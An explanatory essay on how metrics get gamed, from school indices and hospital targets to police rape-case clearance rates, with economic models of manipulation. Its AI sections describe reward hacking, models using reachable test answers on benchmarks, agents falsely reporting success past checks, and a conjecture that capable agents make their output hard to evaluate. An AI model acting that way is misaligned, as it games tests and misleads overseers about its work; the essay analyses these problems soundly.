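# Metrics that resist gaming: simple robust indicators and rich manipulable ones

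## Simple metrics, composite indices and gaming

A metric is a number that someone records by a stated procedure and then uses to judge, rank or reward. Examples include school league tables, hospital waiting times, bank capital ratios and the test scores of AI models. In each case, the people who gain from a good figure can often improve it without improving what it stands for. Designers must therefore choose between a simple figure, which may be hard to fake but leaves a lot out, and a rich index, which takes in more but can be manipulated in more ways. Economists, social scientists and computer scientists have all encountered this problem, mostly independently, and there is no general answer to which kind of metric is better.

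Parents and the education ministry care about how well a school educates children, but nobody can observe this *true quality* directly, so the ministry has to use something it can record. One option is the attendance rate, which is the number of days pupils were present divided by the number of days they should have been. This is a *simple metric*, made from one or two counted quantities by a rule that leaves no room for judgement. The other option is a 20-part score in which attendance is only one part, alongside others such as test results, staff turnover, a parents' survey and an inspector's mark for leadership. To calculate this *composite index*, the ministry puts each part on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

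*Gaming* means raising a metric without raising the true quality. Suppose the school has 500 pupils and a 180-day year, or 90,000 pupil-days. Pupils attend 83,700 of these, so the attendance rate is 93%. The head then persuades the families of ten pupils who attend half the time to take them off the roll. This removes 1,800 possible pupil-days but only 900 attended ones, so the rate rises to 93.9% even though no child has spent an extra day in class. The head is the *adversary* here, meaning whoever gains from a higher number and can act on it. An adversary need not be malicious, and the head may honestly think the ten pupils would do better elsewhere. A bank, a government or a piece of software can also be an adversary.

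### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, though his original remark was much narrower than its reputation suggests. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money stock to help control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money stock, and each country tended to pick the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart grants in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. Bad luck in the choice doesn't explain this very well, because picking the series with the best past record should lead to some disappointment but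 leave that series about as unreliable as the others.

Goodhart told a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, clarifies that these regularities are real, not flukes, but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If the rules change, the pattern can disappear even if nobody cheats.

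Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied the evaluation of public programmes, described a problem much closer to cheating, also in the 1970s. He argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thought that the schooling or policing itself would get worse along with the number, and one of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a force counts as solved. He also trusted Chicago's census more than its vote count, although elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, because until shortly before he wrote nobody had used the census to hand out jobs, money or power. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks that Campbell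 probably had the idea first, and distinguishes his focus on participants who exploit a metric from Goodhart's focus on an inference that fails when the rules change.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the sentence most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a critique of the auditing of British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, she was talking about exam performance. A year earlier, Hoskin had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and had called that Goodhart's law.

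The rewording is catchy, but taken literally it gives no basis for choosing between metrics, because every metric becomes unreliable as soon as anything depends on it. Campbell's version makes this a matter of degree, so a ministry choosing between two metrics can ask which will stay reliable longer under the same pressure.

### Neglect, weights and places to push

The best reason to want a rich index is that people tend to neglect whatever a simple metric leaves out. Manheim gives the example of a school where reading and arithmetic each make up 50% of the measured outcome, and science, art and physical education make up 0%. A head who responds to that incentive will take time away from all three. Adding even a crude measure, such as hours spent in arts classes, reduces that incentive somewhat. The richer index has better *coverage*, the share of the true quality that a metric reflects at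 all.

A second argument is that different parts of an index tend to call for different behaviour, so gaming all of them at once is hard. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, repeat the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The change is plausible, but they give no evidence that lawyers gamed the new system less.

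Thomas and Uminsky want a slate of metrics shown side by side and warn against combining them into one score. Manheim makes a related point about ranked education results. When areas have different mixes of pupils, one that looks worse overall can serve every subgroup better, and a single total hides this.

To add the parts up, the ministry needs weights. Say school A scores 80 on tests and 50 on everything else, while school B scores 60 on both. If tests carry a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and everything else carries the remainder, A's total is 80*w* + 50(1 − *w*), or 50 + 30*w*. B's total is 60 whatever the weight. A ranks higher when *w* is above one third and lower when it is below. Facts about the two schools can't determine whether tests should count for 30% or 40%, so the order depends on whoever sets the weight. This is one form of *discretion*, meaning a choice in recording, modelling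 or weighting that is left to someone with an interest in the result.

Authorities that set targets can share that interest with the schools. Goodhart observed that they often want to show that they met a target, and may be lenient about manipulation they have noticed so that they can claim success. A minister who promised better schools by the next election has much the same reason as a head teacher not to question the numbers closely.

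A composite index also has more parts that a school can manipulate. With 20 equally weighted parts, each carries 5% of the total, so a rise of ten points in the parents' survey adds half a point overall. A school could perhaps get that by handing out the forms at the summer fair. Half a point may be enough in a tight ranking, and the school has 19 other parts to try. It will choose whichever part is easiest to raise, and formal models of manipulation are largely about that difficulty. Manheim notes that the evaluator has to defend every measure added. Complexity can confuse people trying to game an index, but it can also stop its designers from seeing how someone might do it. Adding parts that share a weakness doesn't help. For example, testing ten subjects instead of two is no protection if pupils cheat on tests.

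A simple metric is much easier to audit. An inspector can check a school's attendance by counting heads, whereas checking a 20-part score would take a team, who would have to agree on what terms like "leadership" mean. People also understand what would raise a simple metric, which matters if the aim is to motivate them, and Manheim expects complex metrics to do worse at this. The drawback is that the person being judged gets no credit for anything outside the metric. Under an attendance target, pupils who would otherwise have stayed at home may come in and sleep, or disrupt the lesson. An audit would find nothing wrong, because the count would be accurate.

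Campbell described a grimmer case from the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were huge and impossible to verify, so American officials introduced the "body count", a measure meant to be conservative and checkable because it included only the dead whom the enemy had left on the battlefield. The count then became a way to judge battalions, field commanders came under pressure to score well, and having bodies to count became a military goal that competed with holding territory. Although the officials had sensible reasons for replacing the estimates, the body count arguably did more damage than the estimates had.

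### Simple, robust and relevant are different things

Simplicity, resistance to gaming and a close tie to the true quality are three separate properties of a metric, though people who argue for simple metrics often assume that the first brings the second. Manheim lists simplicity and non-corruptibility as separate goals for a metric. An earlier draft of his work, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), includes a case where the two conflict. If the evaluator randomises the weights, the metric becomes less simple but harder to corrupt.

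English hospitals in the 2000s had a simple metric that could still be manipulated. Emergency departments had to see patients within four hours, and the metric was the share of patients they saw in that time. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on a case study by Bevan and Hood, report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to bring extra staff into the emergency department. Some also kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, which presumably delayed the start of the clock, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some of that gap could come from faulty memory or from who answered the survey, so it would be wrong to attribute all 21 points to gaming. But the tactics are documented, and hospitals could use them while still calculating the metric correctly.

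A metric can fail to track true quality even when nobody manipulates it. Height is simple to measure and very hard to fake, and it correlates with skill at basketball. Yet among very tall people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest, as Manheim points out, so a team that picked players purely on height would choose badly. Thomas and Uminsky describe a medical case in which researchers looked for the items in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injury and colonoscopy were among the top predictors, which makes no biological sense. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depends on having access to a doctor and going to see one, so the model was mostly identifying people who used a lot of health care.

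A metric may also track quality well, but only until people start acting on it. For example, students who sit near the front of the class typically get better grades. If the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, the front row fills up and seating is no longer a good indicator of who is learning. It therefore makes sense to assess *manipulability* separately, meaning how far an adversary can move a metric with a given amount of effort or money while the true quality stays the same. A high correlation in old data doesn't measure this, because the data come from a time when nobody was trying to move the metric.

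Manheim mainly catalogues what a designer can do about gaming, and nearly every option has a drawback. The easiest is probably what he calls pre-gaming, which means working out before launch how one would cheat. Keeping the metric secret works for a while, but people infer what the evaluator is rewarding, so secrecy suits one-off uses such as exam questions. Choosing the metric after the fact makes it hard to game, but people can easily resent the discretion this gives the person choosing. Human judges can catch what a count misses, but people can flatter them. Rewarding people for reaching a set level and nothing beyond it should reduce the temptation to go to extremes, but it can also backfire. After regulators capped the duty hours of airline crews and airlines had to log them, the airlines tried to keep staff as close to the cap as possible, and crews may have ended up more overworked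 than before. Manheim argues that sometimes the right decision is not to use a metric at all. He reasons from examples rather than experiments, so his ratings of each strategy are best read as informed judgement.

### How AI systems are trained and tested

Thomas and Uminsky point out that in AI the measure is the target by construction. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that improve some score. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the model attempts a task such as a maths problem, and a program or a second model gives the attempt a number, the *reward signal*. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this cycle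 many times. The developer's goals affect this process only through that number. If a trick earns the reward, training strengthens it just as it would strengthen real skill, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one reimplementation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the computer player learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. AI also differs from the school in the amount of searching. A head might think of five ways to lift attendance in a year, while a training run can try millions of variations. The *optimisation pressure* on a metric is how hard and how long an adversary searches for ways to raise it.

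After training, developers and outsiders compare models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, it might contain 500 programming problems and score a model by the share for which its code passes certain tests. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during the test, so it doesn't learn from its score. The model runs inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and records the result, and the same model can score quite differently in two harnesses. A benchmark score is a metric like the attendance rate, but the developer and the model can both game it at once. The developer wants a high ranking, and decides what to train on and which results to publish. Training may have left the model with a tendency to satisfy checkers, and if the harness leaves the test answers within reach, the model may use them instead of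 solving the problem.

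## What makes a metric hard to manipulate

How much people game a metric depends on how hard it is to move and what they gain by moving it. Designers often can't change the difficulty, but they can change the gain by giving the metric more or less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2021) work out the best weight in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, a designer sees one number per person or organisation and decides how strongly to respond to it, as when a search engine ranks websites or a college awards scholarships on test scores. The steps below return to the education ministry, which now gives grants to schools according to a score.

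### One number that schools can move

Each school has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ, but the ministry sees only a score *x*. It pays the school a grant *y* = β*x* + β₀. Each extra point of score raises the grant by β, so if β is 0, every school gets the same grant. The constant β₀ sets the average level of the grants.

A school wants a larger grant but has to pay for gaming, and the cost rises with the square of the gap between its score and its true quality. Formally, it maximises *y* − (*x* − η)²/(2*m*γ), where *m* is the manipulability of the metric and is the same for all schools. One more point of score brings in β and costs (*x* − η)/(*m*γ), so the school keeps gaming until the two are equal. That gives

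*x* = η + *m*βγ.

If the ministry puts no weight on the score, *x* equals η and the metric is perfect, so any error in the metric comes from the ministry's use of it.

Suppose *m* is 1. A weak school has quality 0 and gaming ability 1.5, and a better school has quality 1 and gaming ability 0.5. At a weight of 1, both score 1.5, and the ministry can't tell them apart. At a weight of 0.6, the weak school scores 0.9 and the better one scores 1.3. The ministry responds less to each point at the lower weight, but the scores are more informative about quality.

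Gaming does this damage only because schools differ in how well they game. If they all had the same γ, every score would rise by the same amount, and the ministry could subtract that amount through β₀. Frankel and Kartik therefore measure exposure to gaming by *m* times the spread of gaming ability, divided by the spread of true quality. A metric that everyone inflates equally can still rank people well, although inflating it may waste a lot of effort.

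### Why the best weight is lower than the data suggest

The ministry wants each grant to match the school's quality, and its loss is the average squared gap between the two. Assume that quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. With the best choice of β₀, the loss is

(1 − β)² + *m*²β⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too weakly to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from gaming. Gaming adds *m*βγ to the score, and the ministry multiplies this by β again when it sets the grant, so the error in the grant is *m*β²γ, which has variance *m*²β⁴.

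When *m* = 1, a naive ministry that looks at data from before anything depended on the score finds that score and quality match one for one, so it sets β = 1. Its loss is 0 + 1 = 1.00. Paying every school the same would also give a loss of 1.00, so the ministry gains nothing by using the score.

A more careful ministry collects new data each year and re-estimates how well the score predicts quality. The regression coefficient is 1/(1 + *m*²β²), so after a year at β = 1 the estimated weight is 0.5. Schools then game less, and the next year's estimate is 0.8. The following two estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight settles at about 0.68. This is the *fixed point*, the weight that is correct for the data it produces. The loss there is 0.32.

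A ministry that commits in advance to a weight of 0.59 has a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.32 at the fixed point of 0.68, where the weight agrees with the evidence. At the fixed point the ministry is already making the best use of the scores it has, and the loss is nearly flat around that optimum, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm. But even a small reduction in the weight discourages gaming, which makes the scores more informative. At 0.68 the whole loss comes from uncertainty about quality that the scores leave. At 0.59 that part falls to 0.26, and responding too weakly to the scores adds only 0.03.

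The ministry would find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once schools have adjusted to that weight, the data support one of about 0.74. The ministry's statisticians would correctly report that it is underusing the scores, and if it followed their advice every year, the weight would return to 0.68. Frankel and Kartik think a large search engine could keep such a commitment. A college competing with many others probably couldn't, because ignoring useful information about applicants would put it at a disadvantage. They infer that more competition between colleges may make admissions less accurate.

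With a more manipulable metric, the weight may never settle, even if it is corrected every year. For *m* = 3, the same regression formula takes the weight from 1 to 0.10, then to 0.92, then to 0.12, and the weight eventually swings between roughly 0.13 and 0.87. This happens because the ministry keeps overreacting to data from a year when the incentives were very different.

The result depends on how gaming ability relates to what the designer wants to know. Online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, so quality and gaming ability may be negatively correlated. Gaming then narrows the gap in ratings between good and bad sellers, and if gaming is mild enough, the best weight can be above 1. The result can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself. For example, a college may value skill at preparing for a test because it may well predict how a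 student does there. With *m* = 1 and no correlation, the best weight is above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to know. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules and present their conclusion as qualitative.

### When a noisy metric beats a perfect one

The following worked example uses Frankel and Kartik's model and loss formula to compare a movable metric with an unmovable one, a comparison they don't make themselves. It assumes the same unit variances and no correlation.

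Suppose the ministry has a second metric that is noisy but that nobody can manipulate, and its correlation with true quality is *r*. The smallest loss the ministry can achieve with it is 1 − *r*². The first metric is perfect until the ministry uses it, and the smallest loss it can then achieve is the loss at the metric's best weight. The noisy metric is better if 1 − *r*² is less than that loss.

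For *m* = 1, the smallest loss with the movable metric is 0.289, so the noisy one is better when *r*² is above 0.711, or the correlation *r* is above about 0.84. For *m* = 3, the best weight is exactly 1/3, and the loss is (2/3)² + 9 × (1/3)⁴ = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The noisy metric is then better when *r*² is above 4/9, or *r* is above 2/3.

| Manipulability *m* | Loss at β = 1 | Fixed point: weight and loss | Best weight and loss | Correlation an unmovable metric needs |
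|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.77, 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.59, 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.33, 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 100.00 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.16, 0.77 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.84 is high for a crude count. If gaming is mild and the ministry weights the richer metric sensibly, that metric is likely to be the better choice even after people start gaming it. But a naive ministry with *m* = 1 gains nothing from the richer metric, so an unmovable one with any correlation at all would serve it better. The choice of metric therefore depends partly on how competent and disciplined its user is.

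The example favors the simple metric by assuming that nobody can influence it, which is true of few metrics. It also assumes the ministry must choose one metric, when it could use both. Finally, it treats everything a school does in response to the score as fakery. Responses to a metric often involve real work, and a narrow metric then causes a different problem.

### What a strong reward does to everything else

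*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a risk-averse worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount for each unit of measured performance. In the main version of the model, how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on total effort across all tasks. When the employer pays more for one task, the worker gives up more pay by spending time on the others, so incentive pay affects how the worker divides attention among tasks as well as how hard the worker tries.

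So the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker would respond strongly to it. More generally, the case for rewarding a task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication to teach the narrow skills tested. A fixed wage avoids this, though it presumably works only if teachers do a decent job without a bonus.

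In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. Better exam security might have stopped this cheating. But even perfect security would not stop teachers from shifting their effort toward tested skills, because a teacher who drills basic skills all year really does raise them.

This is in tension with the break-even calculation. A heavy weight on a narrow metric makes schools neglect everything else, even if the metric looks safe because nobody can fake it. The correlation of 0.84 doesn't account for the art lessons that schools will cancel as a result. So a hard-to-fake metric needs good coverage or, failing that, a fairly small reward, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's result implies.

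They also suggest dividing work so that no one has a measured task competing with an unmeasured one. For example, a school could have one teacher handle basic skills and another handle higher-order thinking, then pay the first by results and the second a fixed wage. An employer can also limit the competing activities directly. The theory fits some patterns in how firms pay people. Franchise owners face strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores often get no incentive pay, and newspapers may pay freelancers by the word but staff reporters a salary. These patterns could have other causes, so they support the theory only weakly.

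### Weighting several indicators

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the question to scores with several indicators, such as credit scores. A borrower can spread purchases over more cards, which lowers the share of available credit used on each without making default less likely. In Ball's model, each indicator has its own weight, and each borrower has a separate ability to game each indicator. The borrower raises an indicator in proportion to its weight times that ability. A field experiment in Kenya has since estimated how hard it is for real people to manipulate indicators.

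Ball finds that the best score underweights some indicators and overweights others, so that the score stays correct on average. An indicator is underweighted if its weight is lower than a lender would choose after seeing the indicators themselves. When the indicators' errors are uncorrelated, indicators rank from most underweighted to most overweighted in increasing order of σ_ε³/σ_δ, where σ_ε is the noise in the indicator without gaming and σ_δ is how much people differ in their ability to game it.

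A precise indicator can therefore be more underweighted than a noisy one. A lender would like to rely on it heavily, which attracts a lot of gaming, so the lender gains more by underweighting it. The precise indicator still gets more weight in absolute terms if the two are equally exposed to gaming.

Ball's best score also works only if the lender can't see the separate indicators behind it. A lender who saw them would reweight them to suit the latest data, and borrowers would game them in response, much like the ministry drifting back to 0.68. Giving the lender only a single number prevents this. Ball's result conflicts with Thomas and Uminsky's advice to show metrics side by side, and it gives a reason other than coverage to use a composite index.

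The gain from showing the lender only a score can be tiny. Ball uses an example with two equally precise indicators, where people's ability to game the second varies twice as much. Without gaming, each would get a weight of 1/3. Solving his equations gives weights of 0.34 and 0.28 if the lender sees both indicators, and 0.35 and 0.27 in the best score. The score reduces the loss only from 0.3770 to 0.3765, and a lender who could commit to any linear rule would still lose about 0.375. Other cases may offer more, but this gain hardly seems to justify hiding the indicators. Ball told MIT that reweighting can't completely remove the effects of gaming but might "potentially do better".

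### Sums, minimums and vetoes

The decision to add indicators together matters more than the weights they are given. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) assumes that each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to raise, and that only some features reflect real improvement. Someone who needs to reach a pass mark on a weighted sum will raise whichever feature adds the most to the score per unit of effort. If raising that feature is pure gaming, nobody has a reason to improve, even when improvement would also have earned a pass.

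Suppose a school's index is the average of a parents' survey and its test results, and both are at 60. Raising the survey by a point costs £100 in free food at the summer fair, and raising test results by a point costs £2,000 in good teaching. To reach 65 overall, the school can raise the survey by ten points for £1,000 or the tests by ten points for £20,000, so it buys the food. Now the ministry adds a third indicator, also at 60, which costs only £20 a point to raise. The school needs 15 extra points in total, but it can get them all from the new indicator for £300, so widening the index has cut the cost of gaming it by 70%.

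With a minimum, the index equals the school's worst indicator. To get from 60 to 65, the school has to raise both the survey and the tests by five points, which costs £500 + £10,000 = £10,500. Adding the cheap third indicator raises the cost by £100. Most of the cost comes from the tests, because the school can't avoid improving them. A veto has a similar effect, for instance if no school can pass with test results below 65.

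Assuming that every point on an indicator is equally hard to gain exaggerates the contrast between a sum and a minimum a little. If each further point is harder to gain than the last, as in Ball's model, a school gaming a sum will raise every indicator somewhat and the easiest ones most. A ceiling on each indicator also limits how much a school can gain from any one of them. But a sum still lets a school make up for missing hard points with easy ones, which a minimum doesn't allow.

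AI evaluations also have to choose between averaging several checks and taking the lowest score. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI coding agents can build games that follow a written design, averages an inspection of the source code, a replay, and a playtest that adapts as it goes. Some of the required rules got full marks from the source-code judge but failed in the playtest. The mismatch isn't necessarily gaming, since code can easily look right and not work. But an agent that had learned to write plausible-looking code would still get credit for it under an average, whereas it would get none if only the lowest score counted. Across nine agents, 30 of the 36 pairwise orderings stayed the same however the three checks were weighted, and the top three never changed places. Weights matter less when the best competitors lead on every measure than when competitors have different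 strengths.

Scoring a school by its weakest indicator gives no credit for excellence on the others, and one faulty measurement can fail a good school. If each of 20 vetoes has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound school, about 64% of sound schools will fail at least one. Vetoes therefore make most sense when they are few and accurate, and when failing any one really does make the whole thing unacceptable.

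### Independent checks

Vetoes look particularly attractive for catching false claims, because a cheat has to get past all of them. Su (2026), in the preprint *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, quantifies this for AI agents that do errands for a user over a long period and report on their own success. If check *k* catches a false claim with probability *s*ₖ, and the checks are independent, a false claim escapes all of them with probability equal to the product of the terms (1 − *s*ₖ). Su concludes that the rate of gaming can't exceed this product. Four mediocre checks that each catch half of all false claims would let through at most 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, which sounds very encouraging.

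Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false, but the argument supports the 6.25% bound only for the share of all claims that are both false and undetected. Suppose 90% of an agent's claims are false. Four such checks let through 5.6 false claims in every 100, alongside the 10 true ones, so 36% of the accepted claims are false. The bound might therefore badly mislead someone relying on the accepted claims.

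The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose a fifth of false claims exploit a weakness that all four checks share, and the checks are independent for the rest. Each check still catches half of all false claims if it catches 62.5% of those that don't exploit the weakness. The share that escapes all four is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴, or about 21.6%, more than three times Su's figure. Adding more checks with the same weakness can't bring it below 20%. The share will be higher still if an adversary finds the weakness, because they will then make every false claim exploit it.

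Su acknowledges part of this, asking anyone who uses the measure to report where independence fails and noting that the assumption breaks if an agent can influence which check it faces. In the preprint's simulation, replacing a review on several metrics with a review on one raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%, while removing verification altogether raised it to 13.7%. A separate experiment gave real language models short tasks with external checks and found almost no false claims, so it couldn't really test the bound.

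The arithmetic supports using several checks when they fail for different reasons. Running a program and having an expert read it plausibly do, but readings by four similar AI models probably don't, because the models may all accept the same well-written nonsense. The number of checks is easy to count and report, but the overlap in what they miss matters more and is very hard to measure.

### When the adversary can weaken the evaluation

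So far the metric has been fixed. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (March 2026), Wang and Huang apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI, then ask what happens if the agent can make itself harder to evaluate. In their basic model, an AI agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its output, and the evaluator rewards only some of them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' actual goals, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang show that whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluator doesn't reward, at least if all qualities respond to effort in the same way.

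In a simple example using their formula, two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator rewards only one, at its true value. The ideal split of effort is half and half. At λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the rewarded quality, and the total value is about 5% below the best possible. At λ = 0.9, it puts in 99%, and the total value is about 23% below the best possible. Moderate distortion of effort reduces total value only slightly here, because the neglected quality still gets the first and most productive bit of effort.

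They also argue that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluator with five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This calculation assumes that every interaction matters equally, which is unlikely.

In reply to one objection, Wang and Huang claim that an evaluator who judges the whole output with a single score covers only one quality, because the score is one number. This argument is also weak, because a single number can depend on many qualities, as a 20-part school index does, and a score that matched the designer's goals exactly would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) examines the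 related question of when a reward can't be hacked.

Wang and Huang conjecture, but say they have not proved, that an agent starts to degrade its own evaluation once its capability passes some threshold. They suppose that an agent can spend some of its effort on producing output that is hard for its evaluator to assess, without touching the evaluator's code. A weak agent gains more by putting that effort into its actual work. As the agent becomes more capable, extra effort on the work brings less and less, while confusing the evaluator may bring more. There could then be a range in which a more capable agent leaves its designers worse off, even though its objective hasn't changed.

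The first step is plausible even if the agent isn't acting strategically, because longer and more intricate output is generally harder to check, so a fixed evaluator will cover less of it. The threshold is much less certain. Wang and Huang argue that the gains from manipulation start below the gains from honest work and end up above them, but they haven't shown that the two cross only once. Whether they do depends on formulas that nobody has measured for a real system. Wang and Huang propose testing the idea by measuring how much manipulation agents attempt as their capability rises, which would require agents capable enough to attempt it.

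## Police clearance rates

The clearance rate is the number of crimes the police have cleared, meaning roughly solved, divided by the number they have recorded. It is one of the simplest performance measures, and police use it to argue for money. In 2016 Brian Manley of the Austin police in Texas told the city council that the force's clearance rates for violent crime far exceeded the national average. He called such rates a "very critical and appropriate measure of our performance", according to ProPublica's *When it comes to rape just because a case is cleared*.

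Police can fudge the clearance rate because they produce both of the counts that go into it, and deciding what to count leaves a lot of room for judgement. An arrest is hard to invent because it leaves a named suspect and a court file, but not every clearance involves an arrest.

### What counts as cleared

In the United States, police can clear a crime by arrest or by "exceptional means". To clear a crime by arrest, police must have arrested at least one person, charged them and turned them over to a court, according to the FBI conditions quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Definition of 'Clearance' in Crime Statistics*. The FBI's *More About Clearances* explains that the FBI counts offences rather than people, so one arrest can clear several crimes. A clearance can also relate to a crime from an earlier year, so the annual rate is not quite the share of that year's crimes that police solved.

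Police can clear a case by exceptional means when they know who did it but can't make an arrest. According to the IJIS Institute's *Exceptional Clearance Data Element in NIBRS* (2025), they must have definitely identified at least one offender, have enough evidence to arrest, charge and prosecute, and know exactly where the offender is. One of five reasons must also apply: the offender has died, prosecutors have declined the case, another jurisdiction has custody, the victim refuses to cooperate, or the offender is a juvenile whom police don't take into custody. Some of these clearances are plainly fair. If a man kills his wife and then himself, police may have solved the murder even though there is nobody to arrest. But in its 2005 edition the FBI combined exceptional clearances and arrests in a single figure, so readers couldn't tell them apart.

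Police in England and Wales have traditionally counted "detected" crimes, which include those that lead to a charge and some that end in an out-of-court disposal. For its report *Crime Recording* (2014), Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary checked 3,842 of these disposals, including cautions, cannabis warnings, community resolutions and penalty notices for disorder. In nearly 500 cases, about 13%, the offender's record called for something more severe. When cautions and charges both count as detections, a force gets the same credit for either, though a caution takes much less work.

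### Raising the rate without solving anything

A police force that records 1,000 crimes and clears 300 has a clearance rate of 30%. If officers leave 200 weak complaints unrecorded, none of which they would have cleared, the rate becomes 300/800, or 37.5%. If they then close 50 of the remaining cases by exceptional means, it becomes 350/800, or 43.75%. They have solved no more crimes, but to reach that rate honestly they would have had to solve another 138 of the original 1,000. Recorded crime has also fallen by 20%, so the chief can claim to have reduced crime.

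When the clearance rate is 30%, one extra clearance raises it by about as much as leaving out 3.3 uncleared crimes. In general, the equivalent number of uncleared crimes is about one divided by the clearance rate, so at 12% one exceptional clearance has the same effect as leaving out about eight. Exceptional clearance therefore has the biggest advantage over non-recording for offences where police solve the smallest share of cases, often including rape.

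### Exceptional clearances in rape cases

In 2018 reporters from the American news organisations ProPublica, Newsy and Reveal examined how police close rape cases. According to ProPublica's *Rape clearance data*, they requested internal records from every major police agency serving at least 300,000 people and obtained data on more than 70,000 cases from over 60 agencies. Nearly half of the agencies that supplied records had cleared more rapes by exceptional means than by arrest in 2016. About a dozen had at least twice as many exceptional clearances as arrests.

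The table gives the 2016 figures for three forces. Oakland's come from *Why Do Oakland Police Dismiss So Many Rape Cases?* in the East Bay Express, and Austin's come from Scripps, Newsy's parent company.

| Force | Rape cases cleared | By arrest | By exceptional means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County | 70% | about 30% | about 40% |
| Oakland | 60% | 13% | 47% |
| Austin | 51% | 17% | 34% |

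Louisville Public Media (2018) reported that police in Louisville, Kentucky, closed 51% of rape cases from 2014 to 2016 by exceptional means, more than twice as many as they closed by arrest.

The public rate was a poor guide to how often these forces arrested anyone. It is harder to say how many of the clearances broke the rules, because that depends on the evidence in each file. In one Baltimore County case, a detective took over a well-documented allegation that a man had sexually abused a 13-year-old girl. He didn't interview the suspect, and when the girl's family stopped responding, he closed the case as exceptionally cleared. After the reporters asked about it, the department said it hadn't had enough evidence for an arrest, so the case didn't qualify. The detective could have suspended the case, but then it wouldn't have counted as cleared.

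Austin's police disputed the criticism. Manley, by then the chief, said exceptional clearances were common because so few victims chose to cooperate. This is fair, since the police can't force a victim to testify or a prosecutor to take a case. But the police also decide when a victim has refused, and how they treat her presumably affects whether she cooperates.

Elizabeth Donegan, who supervised Austin's sex crimes unit for nine years, said a commander had twice told her to recode suspended cases because the city was below the national average for exceptional clearances. She says she never did so. The department transferred her in 2011, and the next year the share of rapes cleared exceptionally jumped by more than 50%. The department says it had found cases wrongly marked as suspended when victims hadn't cooperated. Manley called Donegan trustworthy and attributed the dispute to a difference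 of opinion about the rules. Both accounts could be true, since a commander trying to reach an average might look for cases that did qualify. In either case, recoding a suspended case raises the clearance rate without helping the victim.

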